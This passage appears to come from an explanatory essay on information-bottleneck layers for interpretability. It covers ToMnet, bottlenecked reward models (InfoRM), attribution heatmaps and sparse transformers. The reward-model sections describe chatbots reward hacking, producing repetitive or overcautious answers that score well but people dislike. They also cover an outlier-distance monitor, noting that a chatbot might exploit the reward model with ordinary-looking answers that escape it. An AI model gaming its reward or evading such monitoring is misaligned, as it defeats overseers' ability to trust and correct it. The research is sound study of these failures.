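On a dataset with 200 categories, another classifier's accuracy fell from 74.25% to 60.81%. Guo and colleagues argue that making the pictures less reusable requires accepting this loss, because the details that help the chosen classifier also help the others.

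The KL penalty may account for only part of the drop in accuracy. The four classifiers started almost 12 points apart but ended within about 4 points of one another, which suggests that the new pictures limited all of them. The decoder builds each picture from 512 numbers, which could reduce accuracy even with β at zero, a setting the researchers do not report. In one comparison with ResNet152, halving the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered accuracy from 68.60% to 65.35%, whereas one would expect an increase if the penalty caused most of the drop. The researchers do not report variation between runs, so this difference could be chance.

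The system also switches off latents that seem unimportant. With ResNet152, accuracy rose from 67.44% to 70.12% with this step, but the researchers trained that version for 45 passes through the data instead of 30, which could explain some of the improvement.

### How do researchers measure the benefit?

Researchers can easily measure accuracy on new data, but interpretability is harder to measure, so they usually report a proxy, such as the KL penalty, the number of open latents or a disentanglement score. Each of these proxies can make the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability look simpler than it is.

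An argument that interpretability reduces accuracy is circular if it uses the KL penalty to measure interpretability. Training minimises the error plus β times the penalty, so among the best solutions for different values of β, a lower penalty always comes with an equal or higher training error. A plot of error against penalty will show a trade-off even if none of the networks is easier to understand than the others.

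The number of latents can also be a misleading measure of interpretability. The example rat's simplest network had one latent, which mixed two kinds of behaviour. A weaker penalty produced a network with two latents, one of which tracked only past choices and is probably easier to name. If so, weakening the penalty improved both accuracy and interpretability. Disentanglement scores can mislead too. In the experiments on tabular data, the method whose latents had almost no effect scored highest.

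Miller and colleagues call interpretability "ultimately subjective". They expect fewer latents and simpler update rules to make a model easier to interpret because an expert has less to inspect, simpler models tend to seem more plausible, and a simple model is easier to compare with limited recordings of brain activity. These reasons are sensible, but the researchers did not test them with experts.

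Galliamov and colleagues came closer to a practical test by correcting concepts and measuring how much the final predictions improved. But a program made the corrections: it chose groups of concepts at random and set them to their true values. A person could do better by correcting the most important concept first, or worse by misjudging the picture.

In their theory, Dziugaite and colleagues leave the judgement of whether a model is interpretable to whoever uses it, because the answer depends on the context, the task and the audience. None of the papers compared here reports collecting such judgements from people.

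A direct test could use networks trained on the same data at several values of β. Scientists who know the subject but not the value of β would study plots of the latents, then predict how each network's output changes in new cases. Researchers could also check whether different scientists give a latent the same name, and compare the results with those for an ordinary network explained with post-hoc tools. They could then plot each network's accuracy against how well the scientists predicted its behaviour. The scientists might do best at a moderate β, because a weak penalty leaves too many latents to keep track of and a strong one forces several meanings into the same latent.

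## Can the method be used on large networks, or on networks already trained?

A bottleneck layer can work in a large network if the prediction depends on only a few variables, but a few latents can't hold all the features that a general language model uses. Researchers have added such layers to language models that only score answers, and used the latents to detect when training was going wrong. Researchers have also added noise to a layer of an already trained network to find which parts of an input matter, but this doesn't change the number of dimensions.

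The size of a network is not the main obstacle, as the halo network needed only two or three latents despite its huge input.

### Summarising the character of an artificial agent

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of other neural networks. These were agents, programs that move around a small maze and earn rewards for reaching certain objects. ToMnet has three parts:

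1. The character network receives recordings of an agent in four earlier mazes and summarises them in eight numbers.
2. The mental-state network receives the agent's moves so far in the current maze.
3. The prediction network receives both summaries and the current state of the maze. It predicts the agent's next move, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

The agents belonged to three "species". Some were blind but had a memory, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both. Each agent also preferred one of four objects. ToMnet received neither the species nor the preference. The researchers trained it on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others.

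Without a bottleneck, a summary of two numbers gave poor predictions. A summary of eight numbers gave better ones, but the researchers struggled to see any structure in it. They then turned the eight numbers into noisy latents with a KL penalty and raised β from 0 to 0.01 over 500,000 training steps. Four latents closed, two encoded the species, and two encoded the preferred object.

For blind agents, the two object latents stayed at the standard Gaussian. The penalty should produce this result, because an agent that can't see the objects can't head for its favourite, so its moves contain almost no information about its preference. A latent can therefore carry information for some inputs but not for others.

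The researchers also learned something new from the latents. Agents with sight but no memory formed two clusters with different predicted moves. One group explored the maze clockwise and the other anticlockwise, as if each agent kept one hand on the wall. A readable layer is useful for finding patterns like this, which anyone can check by watching the agents.

The test was quite favourable to the method, though. Rabinowitz and colleagues created the four preferences by relabelling the objects that each trained agent saw, so the 120 training agents came from only 30 separately trained networks. This made the preference exactly independent of everything else about an agent, which probably made it easier to separate. The researchers also named pairs of latents rather than single ones. The eight readable latents describe what stays the same about an agent from one maze to the next, but the prediction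 could also use the mental-state summary, which had 3,872 penalised latents of its own.

The agents needed no changes, because the bottleneck was in the network that predicted their behaviour. The same approach could describe a trained network whose weights nobody can inspect, although it would summarise what the network does rather than how it works inside. It would also need many examples. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists ToMnet's need for a lot of training data as a limitation.

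### Scoring a language model's answers

Developers often train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If this training goes on too long, the chatbot may produce answers that score well but people dislike, such as repetitive or overcautious ones. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

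Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added a bottleneck to the reward model to remove information that has nothing to do with human preferences. The encoder is a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 latents. The decoder is a small network that turns the latents into a score. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the loss is

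loss = ln(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)) + β × (KL penalties of the two answers)

The first term is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer is ahead by 2. A β of 0.1 and 128 latents gave the best chatbots, but each was the largest of the three values considered, so a stronger penalty or more latents might have worked better.

A single score, such as the house price, needs only one latent. A layer with 128 latents works more like a map, in which similar answers lie near one another, since a person could not read it one dimension at a time.

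To measure over-optimisation directly, the researchers used a model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used these to train chatbots. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot's score from the reward model kept rising while its score from the larger model eventually fell. Both scores kept rising when the reward model had a bottleneck, even if the researchers had reversed a quarter of the training preferences.

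They also trained on real human preferences and used the language model GPT-4 as the judge. On questions that tested helpfulness, the chatbot trained with the bottleneck won 54.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 12.0%, and tied the rest.

The follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), repeated the work with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also compared how often the reward models chose the better of two answers. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to an ordinary reward model:

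| Language model | Helpfulness data used in training | Harmlessness data used in training | Four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +0.1 | +0.4 | +1.2 to +6.2 |
| Llama3-8B | +0.2 | +2.4 | +0.5 to +3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 to +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.6 to +2.6 |

The bottleneck made little difference on familiar kinds of data, apart from one gain of 2.4 points. It improved results in all 16 comparisons on unfamiliar data. Some of these gains are small enough to be chance, but their consistency is encouraging. The largest gain, 6.2 points, appears with identical figures in the 2024 paper, so it is not an independent confirmation.

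Chatbots trained with the bottleneck also wrote shorter answers. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer removes information about length, since ordinary reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores even when they are no better. This evidence is indirect, and measuring the mutual information between the latents and answer length would test the claim better.

### Outliers as a warning sign

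In the 2024 study, Miao and colleagues plotted each chatbot's answers in the bottleneck's latent space, before and after the chatbot was trained on the scores. Most answers that GPT-4 judged over-optimised lay far from the answers given before training. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were a less reliable sign of over-optimisation.

To follow this during training, they grouped the new answers into clusters and measured the distance from the centre of each cluster to the nearest original answer. They multiplied each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and added the results. When a chatbot was trained on an ordinary reward model's scores, this total jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared. The researchers proposed stopping training automatically if the total changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. Researchers can therefore use the bottleneck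 to monitor training even when a different reward model supplies the scores.

The follow-up replaced the ordinary (Euclidean) distance used in the 2024 index with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the original answers vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 along one latent and 0.1 along another. A move of 1 is ordinary along the first but very unusual along the second, where it equals ten standard deviations. In a comparison on one language model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the answers GPT-4 had labelled as hacked from normal answers, while Euclidean distance left them heavily mixed.

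Miao and colleagues then flagged every answer whose distance would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the answer came from the original distribution. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and rose sharply later, when outliers appeared. They also subtracted the distance from the score during training, which penalizes answers in unusual regions.

The distance penalty mattered most for prompts about harmful topics, where the bottleneck alone did not stop over-optimisation. The researchers compared the bottleneck alone on these prompts with an ordinary reward model plus the usual safeguard, a penalty that keeps the chatbot's word probabilities close to their original values. (The safeguard also uses KL divergence, but applies it to the chatbot's output rather than to a bottleneck.) The bottleneck won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, and won 25.1%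 and lost 27.3% with Llama3-8B. When the researchers added the distance penalty, it won more often than it lost on both models. The paper's claim that the bottleneck consistently does better therefore holds against other reward models but not against this safeguard.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the warning sign. GPT-4 decided which answers were over-optimised and also judged the contests between chatbots, so the experiments mainly show that distance matches GPT-4's judgements. According to the 2024 paper, those judgements depend partly on how the instructions are worded. An unusual answer can also be good, and a chatbot might learn to exploit the reward model with answers that look ordinary. The 1% threshold is also inexact. The calculation assumes Gaussian data, which the researchers approximate by leaving out extreme examples, and they apply an extra transformation that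 makes hacked answers stand out more.

The 2024 paper also notes that the monitor reacts with some delay and that nobody had tested the method on the largest language models, which are orders of magnitude bigger.

### Adding noise to a network already trained

The reward models start from a trained language model but continue its training with the new layer in place. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, left the trained network's weights unchanged. To find which parts of a photograph an image classifier needs, they added noise to one of its intermediate layers and looked for the activations that could become noisy without spoiling the classification.

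For each activation R in the chosen layer, the method computes

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

and passes Z to the next layer instead of R. The noise ε has the same mean and variance as that activation usually has. At λ = 1 the activation passes through intact, and at λ = 0 noise replaces it completely. The values of λ are the only thing that changes during the search, which minimises the classification error plus β times the KL penalty.

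The penalty is the one given earlier with μ = λr and σ = 1 − λ, where r is the activation's distance from its average in standard deviations. For an activation one standard deviation above average, the penalty is about 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 0.

To explain one photograph, the program starts every λ at about 0.99 and adjusts the values in ten steps, averaging over ten noise samples at each step. It then adds up the bits at each position in the layer and scales the result up to the size of the photograph to make a heatmap. In one example, monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the values of λ, so that the program doesn't have to repeat this adjustment for each new photograph.

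"Restricting the Flow: Information Bottlenecks for Attribution" compares the method with ten other ways of making heatmaps on two well-known image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The method did best in five of six settings. One test measured how well the heatmaps located objects that people had marked with boxes.

Unlike training a network with few latents, this method doesn't reduce the number of variables to interpret. The layer in ResNet-50 has about 400,000 activations both before and after. The search finds new values of λ for each photograph, so no activation acquires a fixed meaning that a person could name and reuse. The heatmap shows where the useful information is, whereas a latent traversal shows how an internal variable affects the output. However, the method works on existing networks and doesn't reduce their accuracy, since users can remove the noise once they have the heatmap.

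Because the penalty is an upper bound on the information, a region with zero bits cannot be necessary for the classification, but Schulz and colleagues point out that the network might still use it when there is no noise. If a photograph shows two monkeys and either would be enough, the heatmap could leave one out even though the original network used both. The noisy network also usually gives the chosen class a higher probability than the original does, close to 1, because the search removes evidence for other classes. The heatmap therefore shows what is sufficient for a classification, which may be less than what the original network used.

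When β reached about 1,000 divided by the number of activations, noise replaced them all and the probability of the correct class fell to zero. The best value was about 10 divided by the number of activations.

### Why a few latents are not enough for a language model

A developer could place three noisy latents in the middle of a large language model. But the model has to handle many topics, such as French verbs, chess openings and tax law, and only a few of them matter in any one passage.

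Suppose a layer keeps track of 10,000 features, such as "this is French" or "this is a question", and any 50 of them can be present at once. Specifying which 50 takes about 312 nats. A latent with σ = 0.1 carries about 2.3 nats, so three latents carry 7 nats and the layer would need about 136. Each latent would then have to represent more than 70 features on average, which nobody could read by moving it up and down. (The numbers are invented.)

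Moving the bottleneck to the end of the network doesn't help much. Choosing among 50,000 equally likely words takes only 10.8 nats, so five such latents could be enough to predict the next word. But they would repeat the prediction without showing what it depends on, like a latent that only encodes the price of a house.

A narrow layer is more promising when a large model has a limited task, as the reward models do, or when researchers want to summarise one aspect of its behaviour.

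### Bottlenecks in recent transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, sometimes contain layers with a KL penalty. Examples include the 2025 reward models and the model in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), mentioned earlier. These examples don't show how common such layers are, and the work on reward models, at least, doesn't test whether a general language model could work through a few readable latents.

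Other recent work uses the theory without adding the layer. In *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers that read their information from one layer of a trained vision-language model. They argued that a good layer for this purpose holds much information about the correct action and little unrelated information about the input. To find such a layer, they measured how well each layer's activations could be used to pick out, from a set of situations, the one that matched a given action.

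On average across six combinations of model and task, using the layer with the best score gave a success rate 3.7 percentage points below that of the most successful layer, while always using the deepest layer gave one 17.9 points below. The most successful layer varied widely. For one model, it was the 3rd of 28 on one task and the 16th on another. These are ordinary layers, with thousands of activations and no added noise, so choosing a better one makes the robot more successful but doesn't make the layer easier to interpret.

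### Many sparse parts instead of a few dense ones

Researchers who want to interpret a general language model mostly take the opposite approach: they allow a very large number of features but let only a few be active at a time. In the example with 10,000 features, a person reading one passage would need to look at 50 named features and could ignore the other 9,950.

A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for the dictionary learning described earlier, works on a model that is already trained. It is a separate network that converts one layer's activations into the values of a much larger number of units, then reconstructs the original activations from those values. A penalty or a fixed limit keeps most units at zero for any given input. Researchers name a unit by reading the passages that activate it.

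The autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole layer, so its units can describe things that are present in the layer but barely affect the output, like the curtains in the estate agent example. Its reconstruction is also imperfect, and the missing part may affect the language model's output. A bottleneck layer avoids both problems because all the information used for the prediction must pass through it.

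Weight-sparse transformers apply the idea to the connections instead. Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each unit receives input from only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tested whether this makes a model's workings easier to isolate. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance, so each circuit was necessary for its task as well as sufficient.

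*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and tested whether a person can explain single weights. In the sparse models, a person could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. The models included one trained on computer code and one trained on simple stories, with the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70m as an ordinary model for comparison. These are tiny next to commercial language models. The paper describes the sparse models as keeping "some language modeling capability", which suggests that the constraint reduces performance here too.

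| | Few noisy latents | Sparse autoencoder | Weight-sparse transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the constraint limits | Information passing through one layer | Units active at the same time | Connections between units |
| When researchers apply it | Usually before training | After training | Before training |
| What a person reads | A few latents that matter for most inputs | The active units for one input | A small circuit for one task |
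| What can go unnoticed | Factors too weak to open a latent | Whatever the reconstruction leaves out | Ways in which an ordinary model works differently |

The last problem in the table matters to anyone who wants to understand an existing model, because training a sparse model from scratch produces a different one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes connecting the two models with bridges, which are linear maps that convert the activations of one into those of the other. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can start in one model and continue in the other while still predicting text well. If the bridges are accurate, a person could find a circuit in the sparse model and use it to change the corresponding activations in the ordinary one. A similar test could check whether the latents of a bottleneck layer added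 to a trained network correspond to something the original network already used.
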